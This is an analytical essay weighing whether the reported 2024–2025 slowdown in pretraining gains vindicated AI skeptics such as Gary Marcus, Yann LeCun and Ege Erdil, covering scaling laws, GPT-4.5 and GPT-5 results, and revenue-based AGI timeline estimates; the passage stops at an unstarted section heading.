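# Did the pretraining slowdown of 2024–2025 prove long-timeline AI skeptics right?

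## The reports of a pretraining slowdown and the three claims drawn from them

The "pretraining slowdown" refers to reports by several news outlets in November 2024 that the newest large language models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less on the previous ones than the companies had hoped. Some critics had said for years that bigger language models would never amount to general AI, and a separate group of researchers expected general AI to take decades. Both could read the news as support for their view. How much it supported them depends on what had slowed down, and the reports were narrower on this than much of the commentary.

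A language model gets most of its training in a first stage, pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of websites, books and other sources. In the next stage, post-training, the company uses human feedback to improve the model's answers and adjust their tone. A pretraining run can cost tens of millions of dollars and take months. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, a Reuters report (Hu and Tong, 2024), noted that researchers may not know how good the model is until the run ends.

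Companies paid for such runs because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that estimates how much a model's prediction error falls as model size, training text and computing power increase. The magazine TIME traced the idea to work at the Chinese company Baidu in 2017, and the name to OpenAI in 2020. No accepted theory explains why the pattern holds, and the classic papers covered much smaller models than companies later built. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the 2020 paper covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a 2022 follow-up, nicknamed Chinchilla, went up to 16 billion. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* for Fortune, reported outside estimates as high as 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in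 March 2023. The laws also cover only prediction error, not how a given drop in error affects performance in coding or mathematics.

By the autumn of 2024, developers had a second way to improve a model. OpenAI had just released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Developers build a reasoning model by training a pretrained one further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, until the model works through a long chain of steps before it replies. Such a model also tends to do better when it gets more computing power while it answers, called test-time compute.

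A "timeline" is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though some definitions require less. Before the reports, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had said that AGI might be only several years away.

### What the press reported, and from whom

The Information, a subscription news site, was the first to report a slowdown, in a story about Orion, OpenAI's next flagship model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* summarised the story on 9 November 2024. According to the main passages, quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had used or tested it said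 that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One of them said it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. The story's sources, all unnamed, also offered a cause: developers had already got most of what they could from publicly available text. The Marketing AI Institute reproduces that passage.

Reuters followed on 11 November with a story by Hu and Tong, who cited three anonymous sources for "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major laboratories without saying which laboratory had which trouble. The story spread because of a source it did name, Ilya Sutskever. He had co-founded OpenAI, was an early advocate of scaling, and had left earlier that year to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, though "plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase. His quoted remarks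 are less definite. He said that the 2010s "were the age of scaling" and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

Bloomberg's report of 13 November, available in full on NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, widened the story to three companies. Two people said OpenAI's Orion had missed the company's desired performance and, as of late summer, fell short on coding questions outside its training. Three people said the next version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. Two described trouble with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said it did better on evaluations than the older version, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

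So all the statements about particular unreleased models came from anonymous sources. The similar accounts from three newsrooms are some evidence, but weaker than they seem, because outsiders can't tell whether the same few employees talked to more than one newsroom. Orion was also unfinished at the time. According to NDTV's text, it was still going through months of post-training.

The companies disputed these reports on the record. Altman posted "there is no wall". An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had not seen "any signs of deviations from scaling laws". That is hard to reconcile with the anonymous account of 3.5 Opus, unless the disappointment concerned something other than the laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, was more careful. On a podcast, he called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing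 but was not certain. Everyone who spoke on the record had a stake in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to expect further progress, while Sutskever's start-up, as TIME pointed out, had less money and computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if scale stopped mattering.

"Below expectations" is also difficult to use as evidence because it depends on how high the expectations were. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought their hopes had been extremely high. He told TIME that some had expected a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

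Sutskever returned to the subject on 13 December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while accepting an award for a 2014 paper. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reported the line that most people remember, "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Sutskever based this prediction on the supply of data, whereas in November he had described results that had already flattened. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, a blog post that reproduces the talk, shows that he compared data to fossil fuel. He then listed what people were trying instead (AI agents, machine-generated training data, test-time compute) and closed with superintelligent machines, which he said "obviously" lie ahead. About a year later, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever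 says a new learning paradigm is necessary* reported that he saw a return from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research", while his company was still pursuing superintelligence.

### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Two unnamed former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. Altman lowered expectations, writing that the model "won't crush benchmarks". According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025), OpenAI had announced earlier that month that this would be its "last non-chain-of-thought model", meaning that all later models would reason before answering.

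OpenAI (2025) wrote in GPT-4.5's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that the model "is not a frontier model". On the same page, the company ranked it below o1, o3-mini (a small reasoning model) and deep research (a research tool) on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" statement hours later, and Kahn could not find out why.

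Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave nearly the opposite account, and The Decoder quoted him in its headline, *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. He said that OpenAI uses its earlier models to predict what the next order of magnitude of computing power and efficiency should bring, and that GPT-4.5 had met that prediction.

Chen and the disappointed employees may both be right. Sevilla estimated that GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-3, whereas Chen described GPT-4.5 as one order of magnitude beyond its predecessor. GPT-4.5 could therefore have matched the scaling laws' prediction and still disappointed people who hoped for another jump as large as the previous one. "Smaller gains than before" can mean smaller than the scaling laws predicted or only smaller than last time, and the anonymous reports mostly support the second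 reading. Outsiders cannot check Chen's claim either, since it rests on the company's own projections.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the new model's publicly available scores with those of GPT-4o, an earlier general model that does not reason before answering, and o3-mini at its high setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
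| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (multilingual) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o on every test listed, so the extra scale probably helped, though the two models differ in more than scale. The small reasoning model is far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on one of the coding tests, but far behind on the other coding test. GPT-4.5 did best on factual knowledge. In OpenAI's system card, it answered 78% of the questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. OpenAI chose these tests and took the measurements itself, but the results suggest that more pretraining and more reasoning training improve different things, and that by early 2025 reasoning training was the more effective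 way to improve performance on anything resembling a mathematics problem.

### Three claims

Readers took at least three claims from all this, often without separating them. The pretraining claim is that larger pretraining runs began to yield smaller gains, which is what the anonymous employees were talking about. The progress claim is that AI capabilities as a whole advanced more slowly. The timeline claim is that AGI is therefore decades away.

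Some commentators moved from one of these claims to the next. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a commentary at Georgetown's law school, Sparks (2024) started from reports that scaling up was losing its effect and concluded that "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end". Bloomberg's reporters went further and wrote that the setbacks raised doubts about whether AGI was feasible. They quoted Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying, "The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit." Others objected at the time. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, called The Information's headline "technically correct" but said that a casual reader would conclude that AI progress was slowing, the opposite of what he was hearing from the laboratories. Platformer took much the same view.

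The mathematics scores show that, on this test at least, the pretraining claim can be true while the progress claim is false. Even if 36.7% was a poor result for ten times the computing power, OpenAI could still offer its users o3-mini, which was produced by a different kind of training and scored 87.3%. The progress claim could also be true without AGI being decades away. If o3-mini had not existed, and AI had improved from then on at half its former speed in mathematics and everything else, a person who had expected AGI in five years should have expected it in about ten. To conclude that AGI is decades away, one needs a further premise, such as that progress will keep slowing or that AGI was very far off to begin with.

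Sutskever accepts the pretraining claim without becoming pessimistic about superintelligence. Someone could just as coherently reject that claim and still be pessimistic, because AGI could be decades away even if every pretraining run did exactly what its developers forecast. The people who said "decades" would then be right for reasons unrelated to Orion.

People who argued over who had been vindicated fall roughly into three camps. The first, the scaling critics, had said that more data and computing power alone would not produce reliable or general AI. The best known is Gary Marcus, an emeritus cognitive scientist at New York University, who told TIME that the field had now "hit a wall" of the kind he had been warning about since 2022. The second, the long-timeline researchers, put AGI, or the full automation of remote work, about two decades away or more, mostly for reasons that have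 little to do with any one model. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI is in this camp, but he did not treat the news as a victory. He told TIME that each order of magnitude of scale needs new innovations, which does not mean that overall progress will slow.

The third camp denies that the reports vindicated anyone. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argued that pretraining is only one part of building an AI system, so scepticism about rapid advances was premature. Sevilla's reason was that GPT-4 was only 19 months old when the reports came out, while the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been 33 months.

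## The scaling critics' case that they were right

Between 2023 and 2025, Gary Marcus repeatedly claimed that events had proved him right. He usually traced his case back to his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the science magazine Nautilus published in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Deep learning, the method behind language models and most other current AI, uses large networks of adjustable numbers that pick up patterns from examples. Marcus thought it suited jobs where rough results will do, such as sorting photos on a phone, but not jobs where one error can kill someone, because it copes badly with cases unlike its training examples.

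### What Marcus argued in 2022

For example, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had run tests on GPT-3. In one, they described a thirsty person with a bad cold who absent-mindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and let the model continue the story. In its continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

Marcus had two objections to the idea that more data and computing power would cure such failures. First, scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, and he argued that better prediction need not bring "genuine comprehension". Second, he called the laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and compared them to Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He also suspected that the limits were already showing. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that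 in models larger than GPT-3, the gains faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he read a Google paper as showing that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

Some of these objections could be right even if others are wrong. If the scaling laws broke down, prediction error would stop falling as forecast. Marcus's claim that the models do not understand what they write could be true even if the error kept falling exactly as forecast. Mark Chen's statement that GPT-4.5 met OpenAI's internal prediction, if true, therefore counts against a breakdown of the laws but not against Marcus's claim.

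Marcus's remedy was to bring back symbols, the basis of ordinary software. A program that computes x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values nobody has entered before, because the rule applies to the variable itself. A neural network learns from examples and works best on inputs similar to them. Marcus wanted to solve this problem of abstraction with hybrid systems, now usually called neurosymbolic AI. As evidence, he cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players cannot memorise the layout. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which combined deep learning with an old symbolic method of searching through possible moves.

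Marcus has since summed up the essay as a prediction that scaling would not solve hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. In 2022 he wrote about truthfulness and misinformation, but he was making much the same complaint. One of his examples was a system that cited unnamed experts on the mental benefits of eating a sock after meditation.

Marcus had hedged in the essay, writing that scaling "may" be running into limits and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. The title had no such hedge, and most of the mockery was about the title. Marcus writes in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, a post from November 2023, that Sam Altman mocked him in April 2022 and that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, posted an AI-generated picture of the essay's title with the words garbled. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined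 in on Facebook that May. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a commentary for Fortune, quotes some of the jokes. Altman asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and LeCun wrote that even cars with AI-powered driving assistance were not hitting walls. Elon Musk circulated a meme on the same theme as late as June 2024.

Marcus had already claimed vindication in the November 2023 post, a year before anyone reported on Orion. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just given a talk in Cambridge, and Marcus took it as agreement with his own view that the field needed a new paradigm. He called this "the sweetest vindication of all". If Marcus read him correctly, Altman had dropped the idea that scaling was enough well before the slowdown reports, and for other reasons.

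### From Orion to GPT-5

In *CONFIRMED*, published in November 2024, Marcus announced that language models had "indeed reached a point of diminishing returns", as he had argued in April of that year. He cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that the industry was adding graphics chips at the same rate as before without getting the same improvement in intelligence. He also cited Amir Efrati of The Information, who had just posted that Orion showed that improvements in the GPT series were slowing down.

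Both items support the pretraining claim, but neither confirms it. Andreessen is an investor describing what he has seen from outside the laboratories, and Efrati's post was a one-line summary of the story, which relied on unnamed employees. Marcus also went well beyond the pretraining claim. He predicted a price war and a possible financial crash. He also dismissed the notion that scaling would turn language models into AGI as "a fantasy", because systems that deal only in the statistics of language have no explicit representation of facts. That may be right, but Orion did not make the argument any stronger or weaker.

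A few days later Altman posted that there was no wall. Marcus replied the same morning, ending with the question "If I am wrong, where is GPT-5?" (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*).

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a company conference that people were debating whether scaling laws had hit a wall, and that these were "not physical laws" but observations, like Moore's law. Marcus described this as Nadella "publicly acknowledging diminishing returns". The fuller quotation is milder. It appears in New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024), a blog post that concludes he was. Nadella welcomed the debate because he thought doubt would encourage new ideas about model design and data. His description of the laws as observations came very close to Marcus's wording of 2022, but he did not say that they had failed.

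By February 2025 Marcus had widened the case. Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, listed these points in the essay's favour:

- Nadella, Andreessen and Ilya Sutskever had all come round, or nearly, to the view that scaling laws are only empirical and that pure scaling will not bring AGI.
- Newer models were to some extent neurosymbolic, a reading that depends on how one understands reasoning models.
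- The field had produced only one more huge leap since the essay, GPT-4, and there was still no GPT-5.
- Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, still invented figures and made reasoning errors.
- Many companies had ended up at about the same level and were cutting prices.

GPT-5's absence supports the claim about pretraining. It also supports the claim about progress if only large gains in every area count. The errors in Deep Research show that an old problem persisted, which could happen whether progress was fast or slow. The price war is a business development that could have happened because every company has reached a ceiling, as Marcus thinks, or because rivals copy one another quickly. He also conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a tool like Deep Research might work, which weakens any claim that AI as a whole had stalled.

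In the Fortune commentary a little later, Marcus attacked the "scaling hypothesis" that simply adding data and chips would be enough to reach AGI. People did hold something like this view. He quoted Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who declared in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that everything was now about scale. But even in the portion Marcus quoted, de Freitas listed making models safer and more efficient, as well as bigger, among the work that remained, so at least some supporters of the slogan believed something less crude.

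Marcus's new evidence varied a lot in quality. The payments company Klarna had retreated from its full commitment to AI, and the makers of a wearable device called the AI Pin had sold the company for parts, but neither is strong evidence about scaling. More relevant was the Stanford Natural Language Processing group's reading of OpenAI's new product roadmap as a "final admission" that scaling up model size, data and spending would no longer lead to AGI. The group had academic expertise, but it was drawing an inference from a roadmap. Marcus's main example was Grok 3, a model from Musk's company xAI with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. When he tried it, its answers included a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it could not label the parts of a bicycle. These examples show that the extra computing power had not eliminated such errors, but we would need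 error rates for both models to know whether it had made them less common.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. Marcus (2025), in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, drew on a post by the machine-learning writer Andrei Burkov, who argued that 30 trillion pieces of training text and 2 trillion parameters had failed to make a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models. "Model and data size scaling are over," Burkov concluded. This is relevant but not strong evidence for the pretraining claim, since one company's disappointing model may reflect that company's mistakes. It also counts against the progress claim, because if smaller models with a different kind of training had overtaken a giant one, developers had found a more efficient way to improve.

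OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, answering the question Marcus had put to Altman the previous November. In *GPT-5 hot take*, his first reaction, Marcus wrote that "AGI 2027" looked more remote by the day. This supports the timeline claim only slightly, since ruling out 2027 leaves 2030 open. In a longer essay on 9 August, *GPT-5*, he called the model "the latest incremental advance", barely better than the previous month's Grok 4 and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. He reported that it still broke the rules of chess and failed at images with labelled parts, and that about 3,000 users had petitioned to get an older model back. On a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

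For the first time, the evidence was mainly about the progress claim, and much of it concerned disappointment. The odds reflected how gamblers rated OpenAI against its rivals, and would have moved the same way if a rival had been improving very fast. Comparing GPT-5 with a model one month old also almost guarantees that the step looks small. GPT-4 had looked like a leap over GPT-3 partly because almost three years separated them. Marcus also did not say how much computing power had gone into pretraining GPT-5, and without that figure a weak model does not show that extra scale had failed.

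In the same essay, Marcus explained what hitting a wall means: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." This is a reasonable reading of the 2022 essay, which had complained about particular dimensions, but it is a much easier standard to meet than what most people understand by the phrase. By this definition, AI can hit a wall while its abilities in coding or mathematics rise quickly, so Marcus can be right about the wall even if the progress claim is false.

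### Newport's article and the change in tone

The most prominent endorsement came that same month from Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, in an article on GPT-5 for The New Yorker. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary for his own readers, Newport wrote that the companies noticed diminishing returns from larger pretraining runs some time after GPT-4. From about the autumn of 2024, they turned to post-training, which improved the models at specific kinds of tasks. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He wrote in the article that no amount of tweaking would turn a Camry into a Ferrari, a line that Marcus quoted with delight in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*.

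Newport thus accepted the pretraining claim and used it to argue for a version of the progress claim, that AI might be about as good as it was going to be "for a while". His argument relies heavily on the Camry metaphor. A Camry's engine limits its performance, but the two sides dispute whether pretrained models have a comparable limit. To support the step from pretraining to progress, he cited GPT-5's lukewarm reception and a remark from Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies calling the 2025 models far more useful than those of 2024. Newport granted that the newer models had made large gains on benchmarks, but he claimed that these gains had not carried over into practical use. That claim is more defensible than saying the models had stopped improving.

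Some of those who repeated the story were less careful. *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, ran under a line saying that progress was "slowing down to a crawl". Quillette's *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* (2025) described industry insiders "reluctantly acknowledging" Marcus's work. Marcus observed that the press had turned him from villain into hero within a week. He also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which most of the academic researchers polled doubted that scaling alone would reach AGI, and added, "They were right." The survey shows that many researchers shared his view, but it also makes his vindication less dramatic, because they already held that view before GPT-5 was released.

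Marcus kept making the claim after the summer. His *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written after the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, cited a keynote in which Rich Sutton expressed doubts about the current approach. Advocates of scaling had long relied on Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, so his change of view helped Marcus's case.

### The argument, step by step

Put together from these texts, the case for vindication runs as follows.

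1. Scaling laws are regularities observed in past training runs, not laws of nature, so they can stop holding.
2. The failures that scaling leaves behind, such as invented facts and breakdowns on unfamiliar problems, are structural. They come from the way the networks learn.
3. Leaders of the industry now concede the first point.
4. Therefore pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power with no new design, will not reach AGI.

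The first premise is true and was uncontroversial by the end of 2024, when even Dario Amodei granted it. But showing that the pattern could stop doesn't show that it had, and the November reports are only weak evidence that any fitted formula had failed.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Marcus explained it best in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Hoffmann's interview with him in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy a number. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training had never required a network to put a 1 in the last place. A child who understood "copy it" would have had no trouble. Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolation,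 filling in between examples they have seen, and poor at extrapolation, going beyond them.

He believes that today's models have the same weakness on a larger scale. When he gives them a variant of the old puzzle about ferrying people across a river, their answers resemble the familiar one but include absurd extra steps. He also cites an October 2024 paper from Apple and an August 2025 study from Arizona State University, whose abstract calls step-by-step reasoning by language models a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. The obvious reply is that a model trained on a large share of everything people have written will seldom face a problem far from its examples, so a weakness that made a tiny network fail in 1998 might matter much less now. A model's failure on a few puzzles shows that the weakness still exists, but more evidence is needed to tell how much it matters.

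The slowdown reports contain almost no evidence on this premise, since they concerned how much the models had improved and hardly touched on what kinds of error remained. The exception is Bloomberg's report that Orion fell short on coding questions outside its training, which fits Marcus's account well but described an unfinished model. The finished model, GPT-4.5, fits his account less well because it did far better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test of facts about people. If much of that gain came from pretraining, scale was reducing factual errors considerably, even though it had not eliminated them. Marcus could answer that he had only ever denied that scale would fix the problem completely, and medicine or driving may require a complete fix.

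The third premise adds no support for the conclusion beyond what the first provides. It matters mainly for the history, because people who had ridiculed Marcus later repeated part of what he had said. None of the leaders he cites had accepted his version of the structural premise. Nadella, by Marcus's own account, went on to recommend test-time compute as the next thing to scale, and Sutskever continued to expect superintelligence.

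The conclusion is therefore plausible, and the reports make it a little more so, but it is narrower than the claim that the skeptics were right. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had already added reasoning training to pretraining, so the leading company was no longer quite pursuing pure scaling. Marcus counts this in his favour, since he had said that the field would need new techniques. But a person can accept that pure scaling fails and still expect AGI soon from scaling plus something else.

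Marcus, the best-known skeptic, claimed to have been right about the route to AGI, but he did not claim that AGI was far off. He wrote in Fortune that it seemed increasingly unlikely "at least in the near term". He told Hoffmann that the better idea the field needs "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". Even while claiming vindication over GPT-5, he wrote that AGI would eventually come, "Maybe in the next decade", which was not far from the dates given by some of the people he was arguing with.

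### The other critics, and LeCun

In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus named Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati, Emily Bender and Ernest Davis as four people who had long argued that language models have "principled limits". Mitchell, a computer scientist, is not the Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face who spoke to Bloomberg about a bursting bubble. Davis has collaborated with Marcus from the GPT-3 tests to a piece on mathematical reasoning in April 2025. Bender, a linguist, was one of the researchers who described language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat a lot and understand little, a phrase Marcus borrowed in the Nautilus essay. Her objection concerns understanding, so it would still apply to a model that performed as well as its scaling law predicted. Marcus's list shows that others shared his view of the limits, but not that they interpreted the news about Orion as he did.

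LeCun is the more surprising ally. He had joked about the wall, but he also answered Marcus seriously in 2022. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Browning and LeCun argued that critics had announced insurmountable walls for neural networks since the 1960s and that each had "proved a temporary hurdle". But they also wrote that "you can’t build human-like intelligence just by scaling up". LeCun had thus agreed, within months of Marcus's Nautilus essay, with the claim that Marcus later said events had vindicated. They disagreed about whether engineers must build symbol manipulation into a system or whether a network can learn it. In his Noema reply, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus complained that Browning and LeCun had begun by rejecting hybrid systems and ended by accepting them.

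LeCun has since become blunter. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Brown University (2026) reported that in a spring 2026 lecture he called the industry's bet that such models would reach human level "complete BS".

He gave his reasons more fully in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun therefore wants systems that first learn an abstract description of a scene, leaving out what they cannot predict, and then make predictions within that description. Physicists do something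 similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

Such a system could serve as a "world model". It would predict the next state of things from the present state and an action, and could then plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In LeCun's view, a pure language model does no such search, and models that generate many candidate answers and select the best one do it only in "a very primitive form". He also argues that training data can't put every question close to an example, because the supply of possible questions is infinite. Companies patch the gaps by paying experts to write model answers, but he expects a system that seemed brilliant to fail suddenly on a question that nobody covered.

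This argument does not depend on a slowdown, and LeCun did not cite one when he made it to Manyika. He could have said the same things about video and planning if every pretraining run since GPT-4 had met its targets. His remedy also differs from Marcus's. He wants machines to search among learned, continuous representations rather than symbols or words, so the success of his approach would do little to strengthen or weaken the case for built-in symbols.

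LeCun, like his opponents, has a stake in the debate. He left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs to build world models, and the company recently raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University. In mid-2026 he told a technology conference that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for data such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). The phrase "hit a wall" appears in that article's headline but not in the remarks it quotes from him. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day match human intelligence in every domain, and that getting there would take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He did not say how long those would take.

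## Researchers who expected decades for other reasons

Marcus and LeCun argued mostly about which methods could lead to AGI, and neither committed to a date. Ege Erdil gave dates, based on different arguments. In April 2025, five months after the first reports about Orion, Erdil (2025) estimated in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that remote work had a 50% chance of being fully automated within about 20 years and about a 30% chance within 10. Remote work here means jobs that people can do from a computer, so the forecast doesn't cover robots.

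Erdil did not consider this view especially pessimistic, and wrote that most people in the world would find 20 years aggressive. Dario Amodei expected AI to surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be a century away.

He had three main arguments, none of them about disappointing pretraining runs. He expected AI revenue to grow more slowly as it got larger. He doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development without more chips and data. He also thought that the ordinary skills most jobs require would be harder for computers than mathematics or coding.

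### How long revenue would have to grow

People who expect AGI within a few years often argue that AI has come so far in the last five that there can't be much left to do. Erdil asked which trend they were extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over, and extending the trend in workers' share of US income gives a century or more. He preferred to extend the trend in revenue, particularly Nvidia's. Nvidia designs the chips that run most AI data centres, publishes quarterly results, and sells to the big technology companies as well as the AI laboratories.

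Erdil then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and by one estimate 46% of US wages go to jobs that people could do from home. Those wages come to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. He cut this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

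At the start of 2025, Nvidia's annualized revenue was about $157 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take seven doublings, so if revenue kept doubling about once a year, it would get there in Erdil's figure of seven or eight years. But he also noticed that since early 2023 revenue had grown roughly in a straight line, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he thought was much too pessimistic.

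Erdil's own forecast lay in between. If revenue grows linearly, its growth rate halves every time revenue doubles. Erdil guessed that the rate would instead fall by about 30% with each doubling, so that each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven take about 26 years. His precedent was internet companies, whose combined revenue, after inflation, doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000 and has doubled at most twice since.

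Erdil granted that the exact figure of 30% matters for the date, but he was wrong to think that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a multi-decade timeline. If growth falls by 20% per doubling, the same calculation gives about 15 years, and if it falls by 10%, about 10 years. A multi-decade timeline depends on a fairly severe slowdown, and the internet boom is only one example of how severe a slowdown can be.

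We now have some data to test this. When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's latest results were for the quarter to January 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). Annual revenue growth was lower in the quarter to October 2025, rose again in the quarter to January 2026, and exceeded 100% in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, *Quarterly Results*, 2026). In November 2026, Nvidia reported that revenue had again more than doubled in a year. We calculated the last two columns below from the published figures.

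| Quarter to | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Doubling time at that rate | Revenue if the straight line had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | 78% | 14 months | $39.3 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | 17 months | $54.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 73% | 15 months | $59.3 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | 12 months | $69.3 billion |
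| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | 12 months | $74.3 billion |

In October 2025, Nvidia's annual revenue growth was still below its rate at the start of the year, which fitted Erdil's expectation that doublings would take longer as revenue grew. Since then, doublings have become quicker. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That would put annual growth at about 91%, so a mild slowdown may be starting.

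If revenue kept growing as it did in the year to October 2026, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about the date Erdil calculated for no slowdown. If his 30% slowdown began now, the date would be about 2040. The same calculation starting from January 2025 gives about 2051. So less than two years without the expected slowdown brings the date forward by about a decade, but a good part of the long timeline remains. Internet revenue also doubled every year for ten years before it stopped doubling.

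The larger problem may be using Nvidia's revenue as the measure. One reader of Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that revenue reflects how many resources go into AI and is little guide to how much work AI does, which seems correct. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's sales were to "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres. They are buying chips for work they expect AI to do, and they could be wrong. The objection weakens Erdil's original argument as much as it weakens any case against him based on the new results.

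Readers with shorter timelines also disputed Erdil's revenue threshold of $20 trillion a year, since AI companies would probably not collect the entire wage bill of the workers they replaced. If they kept a tenth of the value, the threshold would be $2 trillion. AI company revenue was about $20 billion in early 2025, and if it tripled every year, it would reach $2 trillion in a little over four years, in 2029. Erdil's estimate was meant to be rough, and this version is no more reliable, but it shows how much an extrapolation of revenue depends on choices that the data don't determine.

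### Whether AI research can speed itself up

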